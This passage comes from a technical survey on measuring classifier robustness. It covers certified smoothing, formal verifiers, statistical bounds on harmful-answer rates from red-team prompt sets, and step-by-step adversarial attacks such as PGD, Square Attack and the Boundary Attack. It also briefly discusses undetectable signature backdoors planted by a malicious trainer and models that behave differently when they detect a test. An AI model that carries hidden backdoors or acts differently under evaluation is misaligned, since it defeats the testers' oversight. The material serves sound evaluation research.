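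Smoothing can also neutralise a backdoor even if nobody has found it. Writing the 512-bit signature into a photograph changes it by at most 0.09 in L2 distance, so it can't alter the smoothed classifier's answer on a photograph with a certified radius of 1.16. The original classifier remains just as vulnerable. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse noise-averaging as a countermeasure, but warn that it protects only against changes much smaller than the noise. A company that can make larger changes unnoticed could use an error-correcting code so that the checker recovers the signature despite the noise.

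A certified L2 radius of 1.16 is also a modest guarantee for a large photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, alters each by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 can make an L2 change of up to 6.1, about five times the certified radius.

### Proofs that use the weights

To prove that the original classifier is robust, a tester can use a formal verifier, which reads the model's weights. An exact verifier either finds an adversarial example within the distance limit or proves that none exists. One exact method, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), uses mixed integer programming. It suits networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The verifier represents the network with linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for each neuron whose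 input could be either negative or positive, then searches the combinations of these variables. Each such neuron can double the number of combinations, so the search becomes impractical for large networks.

Bound-based verifiers are faster, but may fail to certify an input that is robust. They calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. In the two-pixel example, the weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is 5, and the answer stays "day" while the sum is above 4. If each pixel can change by up to ε, the sum is at least 5 − 7ε. The verifier therefore certifies every change below 1/7, which is the exact L-infinity distance.

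A network could also calculate this sum in two separate neurons and output twice the first minus the second. It would give the same answer for every picture. A simple range calculation, however, treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. It puts the lowest possible output at

2(5 − 7ε) − (5 + 7ε) = 5 − 21ε,

and certifies only changes below 1/21, a third of the true distance. Two models that make identical decisions can therefore get different certificates, while a hard-label attack would give them the same score. Better verifiers keep track of how neurons depend on each other and avoid this error, but their bounds can still be looser for some networks than for others. If a verifier certifies one model up to a greater distance than another, the first may be more robust or just easier to verify.

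Verifiers also have to suit the model's design. One verifier that Cohen and colleagues cite handles ReLU networks, and a later one extends the approach to other kinds of neuron. Decision trees need separate methods, which can exploit a tree's finite number of branches.

The backdoor hidden in the weights limits what any efficient verifier can achieve. If a method of training random-feature networks always made them robust, a malicious trainer could still add this backdoor. Every input to a backdoored network would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient algorithm could distinguish that network from a robust one. A verifier that certified the robust networks and never certified a vulnerable one would distinguish them, so under the lattice assumption, no such efficient verifier can exist.

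### Failure rates from random tests

A tester can also use queries to estimate how often a model fails, without proving anything about a particular input. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. The calculation works for any architecture, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge detects every failure. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

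Prompts in a test set often share a template, so they aren't independent. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard approximation, 520 such prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

The 3/n limit describes an average over the tester's inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for failures among inputs that the tester would almost never draw. The signature backdoor is an extreme case, because random tests practically never contain a valid signature, but the company can produce one for every input. An attacker can also succeed without searching, by sending many random prompts. A failure rate of 0.57% is compatible with 520 clean results, yet at that rate another 520 random prompts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

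Test prompts may not represent ordinary use either. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

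### Testing for rare failures

Rare failures require very large random tests. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, an unacceptable rate p and an acceptable rate of half that. A run of n clean results favours the acceptable rate by a factor of

F = ((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))ⁿ.

For small p, reaching a given factor takes about 2 ln(F)/p tests, so a failure that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many. Kaur gives these figures:

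| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean tests for a factor of 2 | For a factor of 10 | For a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If no one can run more than 100,000 tests, a result with no failures can't reach even a factor of 2 for failure rates below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that testers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of writing more prompts. A stricter judge may also help, because counting borderline answers as failures raises the rate the test has to detect.

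In this calculation, a single harmful answer can favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five harmful answers at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so exactly one favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5. In either case, a harmful answer that the tester can reproduce shows that the model can give it.

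Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is only 22.6%, so even if both models get the same prompts, the test will usually miss this twofold difference in failure rate.

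When an attack learns from earlier answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. For a second independent trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. At Kaur's success rates of 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, two independent campaigns are 81 times as likely to both fail if the model is safe as if it is unsafe.

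The tester can estimate the first of those success rates by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, such as one with a planted fault. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model that really is safe. Kaur also warns that if the target behaves differently when it detects a test, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than calculated.

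## Image classifiers attacked with and without gradients

When testers can't prove that a model is robust, they have to rely on attacks, and they can judge an attack by running others on the same model. Several research groups have done this with image classifiers, attacking each one both with and without gradients. Since the model is the same, any difference in the results comes from the attacks. These experiments are good evidence of the attacks' strength but weaker evidence of which of two models is more robust, because an attack may suit one model better than the other.

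### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It searches for the most damaging input within a fixed distance ε of the original. With the L-infinity measure, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image and change each value at random by at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.
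3. Move each value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to that limit. If it is outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back inside.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

The fourth step is the "projection". As a formula, each round is

x ← Π(x + η · sign(∇L(x))),

where Π stands for moving the values back within their limits.

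The two-pixel classifier outputs "day" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 4. An attack on the picture (0.6, 0.8) can change each pixel by at most 0.15, in steps of 0.0375. If the random start is (0.70, 0.75), the sum starts at 5.1. Each step darkens both pixels by 0.0375. The third step would take the second pixel to 0.6375, which is below its minimum of 0.65, so the attack moves it back to 0.65. The first pixel keeps getting darker until the seventh step, when it reaches its minimum of 0.45. The sum is then 3.95, and the output changes to "night".

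PGD can't get stuck on this classifier, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient's direction varies with the input, so the attack can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the perturbation limit. Restarting from another random point sometimes helps.

### The cost of estimating a gradient

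With white-box access, a tester can compute a network's whole gradient in roughly the time of a few ordinary runs. A black-box tester who receives scores can estimate the gradient one input value at a time, by raising the value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the two scores. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating one gradient this way takes 536,406 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take more than 10.7 million.

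Changing all the values at once needs fewer queries. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) did this with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA moves each value up or down at random by a small amount v, queries the model, then queries it again with every move reversed. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2v, is the slope in that direction. This slope is the estimate for each value that first went up, and its negative is the estimate for each value that first went down.

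In the two-pixel classifier, the true slopes of the sum are 3 and 4. Moving both pixels up gives a slope of 7, so the estimates are 7 and 7. Moving the first up and the second down gives a slope of −1, so the estimates are −1 and 1. Averaging the two estimates for each pixel gives 3 and 4, the true slopes. For a large image, a tester can average over far fewer directions than the image has values and accept some error. Using 100 directions takes 200 queries per step.

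Uesato and colleagues describe methods like SPSA as orders of magnitude less efficient than methods that use the gradient. But SPSA measures the change in score over a finite distance, so it can detect a slope even where a model's exact gradient is zero.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating a gradient at all. Their attack is a random search that uses only the model's scores. With an L-infinity limit, it works as follows:

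1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by ε at random.
2. Query the model and record the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded.
3. Pick a square at a random position. Inside it, set each colour to either ε above or ε below the original.
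4. Query the model again. If the margin has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area of the squares eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. If each square initially covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3.

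Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses only one query per trial, and an unusable gradient doesn't affect it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it needed on average between a third and just over half of the queries used by the best earlier black-box attack. It also beat white-box attacks on some standard tests.

Square Attack can run on any model that returns scores, but Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it around convolutional networks. They chose squares because of how these networks process images, and stripes because they had found the networks especially sensitive to them. A tester who uses the attack to compare a convolutional network with a very different model may therefore find more of the convolutional network's weaknesses.

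### Defences with unusable gradients

By 2018, attacks like PGD had become a standard test, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially.

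They found three causes of unusable gradients, and a way around each:

- **Steps without a usable slope.** Some defences process the image before classifying it, for example by rounding its values. The attacker runs this step normally, but calculates the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This works because the processed image looks much like the original.
- **Random choices.** If a defence resizes each image at random, a single gradient reflects only one random choice. The attacker averages the gradient over many.
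- **Long calculations.** Some defences run an optimisation on each image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through all the steps. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through them.

Under these attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six defences and to 55% for the seventh. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the defences also used, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made during training. The new attacks were all white-box, as were the poor tests they replaced.

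Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, partly with black-box attacks. They ran a stronger attack on each of four defences that had done well against transfer attacks. The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under stronger attack | Stronger attack |
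|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA, using scores |
| PixelDefend, which first makes the image more typical of the training data | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA, using scores |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradient averaged over random choices |

Black-box queries revealed weaknesses in the first two defences, and gradients revealed weaknesses in the other two. The transfer attacks overstated the robustness of all four. The denoising network had won the 2017 competition that allowed no queries. The transfer attack on it used the undefended classifier as the surrogate, and the images it made no longer worked once the denoiser had processed them. But the denoiser was an ordinary network with a usable gradient, so PGD could attack the denoiser and classifier together.

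### A check on white-box tests

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and send queries as a black-box attacker would, so the best white-box attack on a model is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better in practice, the white-box tester has not used the extra information properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends comparing the two attacks to detect gradient masking.

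"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists other warning signs: a single large gradient step beats many small ones, allowing larger changes doesn't make an attack more successful, and an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes. Another is that trying 100,000 random points near an image turns up adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, a black-box attack, to check an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not SPSA. This suggests that PGD was working properly on that network, although both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples.

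If a black-box attack outperforms the white-box attack, the white-box test is faulty. The test may also be faulty when the black-box attack does worse, because that attack may just be even weaker.

### Random noise and query attacks

Some defences make query attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. In a 2020 benchmark, Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences did well against query attacks, and that the ranking of models could change with the attack's settings.

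Noise hampers query attacks because they compare small differences in scores. Suppose a new square lowers the margin by 0.01, but the model's random choices change each answer by about 0.1 (one standard deviation). A single comparison then shows an improvement only 53% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker would need to average about 540 queries without the square and as many with it. A white-box attacker can average gradients instead, which is how Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of random resizing to 1%.

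*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists defences designed specifically against query attacks. Some add noise to the input or to the network's hidden layers. Another alters the returned scores to mislead the attacker while preserving the model's accuracy. A hard-label attack does not use these scores, but noise can still disrupt it by changing the predicted label when an image is near the decision boundary.

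A test with a limited number of queries can favour a randomised model over a deterministic one. This advantage is real if the actual attacker's queries are also limited, but it may disappear if the attacker obtains the weights.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since any single attack may fail on some models, Croce and Hein combined four in AutoAttack and fixed the settings for all models. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's raw scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, still works when the gradients are unusable.

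An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, 30 of them the same. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they succeed on 50 images and give 50%. Croce and Hein found that some of their attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

Talluri's (2026) review of evaluation methods, *AUTO-ART*, summarises results for more than 50 defended models. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than earlier tests for all but one of them, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack can also overstate robustness, and Talluri cites a later attack that was stronger on 16 of 20 defended models. The later attack corrects for cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the attack in a poor direction.

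RobustBench bans models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation for each input. These restrictions closely match the three causes of unusable gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found. JPEG compression, random resizing and PixelDefend would all break the rules. The exclusions make the scores easier to compare, but the ranking can't show whether an excluded model is more or less robust than those listed.

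*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported that the ranking covered more than 120 defended models by 2022. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still called it the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, but noted that it includes no ordinary models for comparison. In the ImageNet ranking that Djilani and colleagues used, with a limit of 4/255, Swin-L, a transformer, ranked first with a robust accuracy of 59.56%. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that the same researchers had trained, ranked third with 58.48%.

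### Models that need an approximate gradient

A spiking neural network imitates the way nerve cells send pulses. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and sends a spike when the total passes a threshold. Its output is either 0 or 1, so the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself. To attack such a network with PGD, a tester has to replace this slope with a smooth approximation. A common choice is

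g(u) = α / (2[1 + (παu/2)²]),

where u is the neuron's distance from its threshold and α controls how sharp the curve is.

A sharper curve is closer to the neuron's true behaviour, but its gradient nearly vanishes for neurons far from their threshold. At a distance of 0.5 from the threshold, the approximate slope is 0.29 when α is 2 but only 0.04 when α is 20.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, show how much this choice matters. Their approximation adjusts its sharpness for each neuron during the attack, according to how far that neuron usually is from its threshold. They compared it with older approximations on four adversarially trained networks with different types of neuron. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, all obtained with the same improved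 version of PGD.

| Type of neuron | HART, an older approximation | Standard approximation from training | Adaptive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 79.5% | 75.1% | 88.4% |
| Leaky, with stronger input | 73.5% | 73.2% | 82.4% |
| Non-leaky | 65.2% | 76.5% | 90.5% |
| Parallel | 43.4% | 78.6% | 98.6% |

The network of parallel neurons seems by far the most robust of the four with HART, but it is the least robust with the adaptive approximation, where the attack succeeds on nearly every image. Wang and colleagues explain that HART's formulas came from one particular neuron model, and the parallel neuron works very differently. The standard approximation gives the same ranking as the adaptive one, though its success rates are 9 to 20 points lower.

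The adaptive approximation isn't always the strongest. When Wang and colleagues turned each image into random spikes before classifying it, HART did slightly better, with 63.6% against 62.8%. Success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, so even their best figures probably overstate robustness.

All of their attacks were white-box. A query attack would have avoided the gradient approximation and might have revealed the false robustness of the parallel neurons under HART. It would also have been useful for comparing spiking networks with ordinary ones, because the approximation weakens attacks only on the spiking network, by an unknown amount.

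Fuzzy ARTMAP, an older kind of classifier, has a similar problem. It stores many labeled categories and gives an input the label of the category that fits best. Picking a single winner leaves no useful gradient. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a white-box attack that replaces the single winner with a smooth weighting of all the categories. The paper compares it with two black-box attacks on undefended models, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each of four sets. The limit was 0.35, more than a third of the brightness scale.

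| Images | White-box attack | Transfer from a convolutional network | Square Attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits | 100% | 97% | 64% |
| MNIST digits | 89% | 18% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100% | 41% | 61% |
| EMNIST letters | 96% | 12% | 80% |

The letters model looks the most robust of the four under the transfer attack, and the USPS model looks the least robust. Square Attack reverses their order. Training the surrogate with a different method also raised the transfer success rate on the clothing images from 41% to 84%, although the target hadn't changed.

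The white-box attack's success also depends on how much its weighting is smoothed. On the USPS digits with a limit of 0.20, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of images with the chosen setting but on only 54.1% when the weighting was ten times smoother, which would have made the model look much safer.

Cairns and colleagues also compared methods of adversarial training. One method prepares all the adversarial examples in advance, using an earlier version of the model. On the clothing images, this method gave the best result under transfer attack. Its robust accuracy, averaged over limits from 0.05 to 0.35, was 82.1%, compared with 79.8% for the undefended model. Under the white-box attack, it gave the worst result, 14.9% compared with 24.4%. The same reversal appeared on the USPS digits. Cairns and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to resist the prepared examples but not new ones aimed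 at its final version. They used Square Attack only on the undefended models, so it isn't clear whether a query attack would also have shown the reversal.

### Rankings of defended models

Many black-box attacks that work well on ordinary networks do badly on defended ones. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Against the normally trained network, 11 of the attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images and the best reached about 90%, but none reached 17% against the adversarially trained network.

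They then tested stronger defences and compared the results with AutoAttack's. The table gives attack success rates for seven of their models. LGV is a transfer attack prepared on normally trained surrogates.

| Model | Architecture | AutoAttack | Square Attack | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Convolutional | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
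| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 28.0% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 27.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.1% |

Square Attack alone would greatly overstate the robustness of every model, since its success rate is only 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's. But it ranks the seven models in the same order as AutoAttack does. This is some of the best support for using a query attack to compare architectures, because Square Attack falls short by a similar proportion on convolutional networks and transformers. The support is limited because all seven models had adversarial training, the last four are nearly tied, and the two columns aren't independent, since AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

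ResNet-18 is the most robust of the three ResNet models when measured by the success rate of LGV, the transfer attack, but the least robust under both other attacks.

The model ranked second on RobustBench combines a defended network with an ordinary one. Seven of the black-box attacks, most of them transfer attacks, were more successful against it than against models ranked 17th or lower. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary network is too similar to the surrogates. That would be a weakness against an attacker who can't query the model, and the AutoAttack score doesn't reflect it.

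The choice of surrogate also had a large effect on results for the other models. BASES, an attack that combines surrogates with queries, succeeded against Swin-L on 1.3% of images with ordinary surrogates and on 12.6% when the set included defended ones. Against an undefended ResNet-50, including defended surrogates lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 18%. Using the same surrogates for every model therefore tends to make models that resemble the surrogates look weak and others strong.

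Some robustness measures don't use an attack at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure how fast a model's output probabilities change when the input moves in its most sensitive direction. They calculate the matrix

F(x) = Σ pₖ ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

where pₖ is the probability of label k, and take its largest eigenvalue, which is the sensitivity in that direction. A higher value means a less robust model. The white-box version uses the exact gradients. The black-box version tries random directions, estimates the sensitivity in each from two queries, and keeps the largest.

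For a ResNet-18 classifier, the white-box values were 5.95 on medical images and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The black-box values were 0.0056 and 0.0032, which are lower by factors of about 1,060 and 230, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as an order of magnitude lower. An image has so many pixel values that a random direction almost never comes close to the most sensitive direction.

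Both versions put the two sets of images in the same order, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the measure works without gradients. But the white-box values for the two sets differ by a factor of eight, and the black-box values by a factor of less than two. The comparison also covers only one architecture, so it doesn't show that the black-box version would rank different models correctly. The measure also depends on the model's confidence, so rescaling the raw scores would change the values in both versions without changing any of the model's decisions.

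## One query attack applied to unlike classifiers

Square Attack needs a model's scores, but Brunner's argument for fair comparison requires an attack that needs only the model's final decisions. Several benchmarks have used such decision-only attacks. In most of them, nobody knows the true minimal adversarial distances. Researchers can calculate these distances for ensembles of decision trees, however, so they can measure directly how much the distance an attack finds exceeds the true minimum.

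### The Boundary Attack

Most attacks start from the original image and look for a change that fools the model. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from a large change that already fools the model and then shrinks it:

1. Start from an image that the model already gets wrong. In an untargeted attack, random pixel values will usually do. In a targeted attack, use a photograph of the target class.
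2. Take a small sideways step in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. Query the model. If it now gives the correct answer, undo the step and try another direction.
4. If the answer is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep this step only if the answer stays wrong.
5. Repeat until even tiny steps towards the original fail, or until the query budget runs out.

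The two-pixel classifier, which outputs "day" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 4, shows why the sideways steps matter. The original picture is (0.6, 0.8). If the attack starts from (0.6, 0), a "night" picture, it can move straight towards the original until it reaches (0.6, 0.55), at a distance of 0.25. The sum there is exactly 4, so moving any further would change the output to "day". A sideways step to (0.65, 0.555) gives a sum of 4.17, which is "day", so the attack undoes it. A sideways step to (0.55, 0.555) gives 3.87, which is still "night". From there the attack can move towards the original again, to a distance of about 0.22, close to the minimum of 0.20.

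An attack that sees only labels needs many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge. DeepFool, a white-box attack that treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it, needed about 7 ordinary runs of the network and 37 gradient calculations.

With that many queries, the two attacks agreed well. Brendel and colleagues compared three convolutional networks on 250 ImageNet photographs. VGG-19 was the hardest to fool with the Boundary Attack, followed by ResNet-50 and then Inception-v3. DeepFool and a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner gave the same order. The Boundary Attack's median distances, calculated as square roots of the published squared distances, were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.12 times DeepFool's. VGG-19's lead over ResNet-50 was a factor of 1.7, far more than the difference between 1.24 and 1.15 could produce. This is good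 evidence for hard-label rankings, but only when the networks are similar and the query budget is nearly unlimited.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which masks gradients by enlarging the raw scores. A simple gradient attack failed on them completely. The Boundary Attack succeeded, with changes about 8% larger than for the ordinary network on handwritten digits and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The team calls the distances "fairly similar", which is generous for CIFAR-10. The test can't show whether the distilled CIFAR-10 network is more robust or the attack ended further from the smallest change that would fool it.

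### A competition with 1,000 queries per image

Few testers can send a million queries for each image, and the 2018 *Adversarial Vision Challenge* allowed 1,000. Participants could enter a model, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack, and the organisers ran the entries against each other on photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. A model's score was its median L2 distance under the five best attacks. If an attack found no adversarial image, the organisers used a plain grey image instead. The five best attacks were those that needed the smallest changes to fool the five best models, so the rankings of models and attacks depended on each other until a final round on 500 secret images settled both.

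Even with this small query limit, testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images would take two billion queries, or up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The organisers used knockout rounds instead, which cut the maximum to 82 days.

The competition's rules required each model to process one image at a time, keep no memory of earlier images, and always give the same answer to the same image. Under these conditions, the score from a fixed hard-label attack depends only on a model's decisions, but some models are excluded. A classifier that resizes each image at random can give inconsistent answers, and a service that blocks users after a suspicious series of queries has to remember earlier ones. Models also had to answer within 40 milliseconds, which ruled out defences that run long calculations. RobustBench's entry rules also bar random choices and per-image optimisation, so a black-box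 benchmark isn't much more inclusive here, and the main difference is that the competition could accept a decision tree.

The competition drew more than 3,000 submissions, with 352 participants in the model track, 96 in the untargeted track and 63 in the targeted track. It provides little evidence about architecture, because the three winning models were all convolutional. All three also relied on adversarial training. The winner combined three ResNets of different depths, and the runner-up combined two ResNets with an Inception network.

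The winning attacks were also better suited to some architectures than others. The top three entries in both attack tracks all used convolutional surrogates. Some generated complete adversarial examples on the surrogates and tried them on the target, while others used the surrogates to choose a starting image or guide a Boundary Attack. The team that won the untargeted track found that adversarially trained surrogates worked better, and those surrogates closely resembled the winning defences. A very different model might have scored well just because it didn't resemble the surrogates.

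Afterwards, the organisers tested the three winning models and two baselines with four gradient attacks. The winners had clearly beaten the baselines in the competition, but their advantage carried over to the white-box test only "to a small extent". With 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer to the gradient attacks' results than the baseline attacks had.

### Brunner's comparison of networks

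Brunner, whose team came second in the targeted track, later used a similar attack to compare a wider range of classifiers, including some of the first vision transformers. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are mainly of interest as a test of the method.

He took 200 ImageNet photographs and gave each a random target class. The attack had 15,000 queries to produce an image that the model assigned to that class, with an L2 change below 25.89. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, this limit equals changing every value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. All attacks worked at this resolution, and each model's own software then resized the image, so the attacker never learned the model's true input size.

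The original Boundary Attack succeeded on only 35% of these tasks against Inception-v3. Brunner's version takes random steps using smooth, blotchy noise instead of independent noise for each pixel, and concentrates the changes where the current image still differs from the original. This raised the success rate to 86%. Tilting each step slightly towards the gradient of a convolutional surrogate raised it to 94%.

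For the benchmark, he ran a version without a surrogate and a stronger version with one. The stronger version also started from a better image, the original photograph with a small, distinctive patch of the target class pasted in. The median in the table is the number of queries by which half of the attacks had succeeded.

| Model | Median queries, no surrogate | Median queries, with surrogate | Success after 15,000, no surrogate | Success after 15,000, with surrogate |
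|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3,451 | 1,016 | 88% | 97% |
| Inception-v3 | 4,751 | 954 | 86% | 97% |
| ResNet-101 | 4,297 | 941 | 81% | 94% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 6,631 | 1,454 | 73% | 94% |
| EfficientNet-B7, Noisy Student | 6,374 | 1,335 | 72% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 3,724 | 1,163 | 92% | 99% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 4,549 | 1,565 | 86% | 96% |

Without a surrogate, the larger transformer, ViT-L/16, was slightly easier to attack than Inception-v3. With one, attacking it took over 60% more queries than attacking Inception-v3, and its median query count was the highest of any model. The surrogate was usually ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The stronger attack cut the median by a factor of 3.4 to 5.4 for the convolutional networks, but only by 3.2 for ViT-B/16 and 2.9 for ViT-L/16. Brunner suggests that adversarial features transfer less well from convolutional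 networks to transformers. He points to the attack's slow start on ViT, which suggests that the pasted patches helped less there.

ViT-L/16 was the hardest model to attack by median queries, but not by success rate. After 15,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 96% of images for ViT-L/16 and 94% for ResNet-101 and both EfficientNets. That difference is only four images out of 200, so these models are practically tied. Without a surrogate, the attack succeeded on 72% or 73% of images for the EfficientNets and at least 81% for the other models. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it almost disappeared under the stronger attack.

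An attacker who has only a convolutional surrogate would find ViT-L/16 slower to attack, but to find out whether transformers are harder to attack in general, a tester would have to repeat the experiment with a transformer as the surrogate, which Brunner didn't do. He also had to give ResNet-101 a different surrogate, because a model can't fairly serve as a surrogate for itself, so the nominally fixed attack wasn't quite the same for every model.

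The models differed in training data as well as architecture, since the transformers and EfficientNets had been trained on far more images than the other networks. Without a surrogate, the query counts for the two transformers differed by 825, four times the gap between ViT-L/16 and Inception-v3.

Like the competition, the benchmark had a time limit, giving each model an hour to answer 15,000 queries, or about four images per second. This ruled out the largest transformer, the largest EfficientNet and a detector that runs each image more than 1,000 times. Brunner made one randomised defence fast enough by averaging its answer over 8 altered copies of the image instead of the usual 16. Many of the other defences he tested gave no real protection. Adversarial training slowed the attack most, but the attack still succeeded in more than 45% of cases.

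### Hand-designed features

Before deep learning, most image classifiers had separate stages. Engineers designed a feature extractor that described an image by its edges and corners, and a simple classifier then learned to label these descriptions. Brunner wanted to compare these older systems with neural networks.

He built nine of these systems from two feature extractors, SIFT and HOG, and three simple classifiers: logistic regression, support vector machines and boosted decision trees. The systems couldn't handle all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so he used ten. The best system reached 55% accuracy, while an Inception-v3 network trained on the same images reached 91%.

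Without a surrogate, Inception-v3 was the easiest of the ten models to attack, with a median of 1,037 queries. The hardest was a system that used SIFT features and logistic regression. Its median was 3,002 queries, and the attack failed on 24% of its images. That system classified 43% of clean images correctly. A system that used HOG features and a support vector machine had the same accuracy but a median of only 1,157 queries, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

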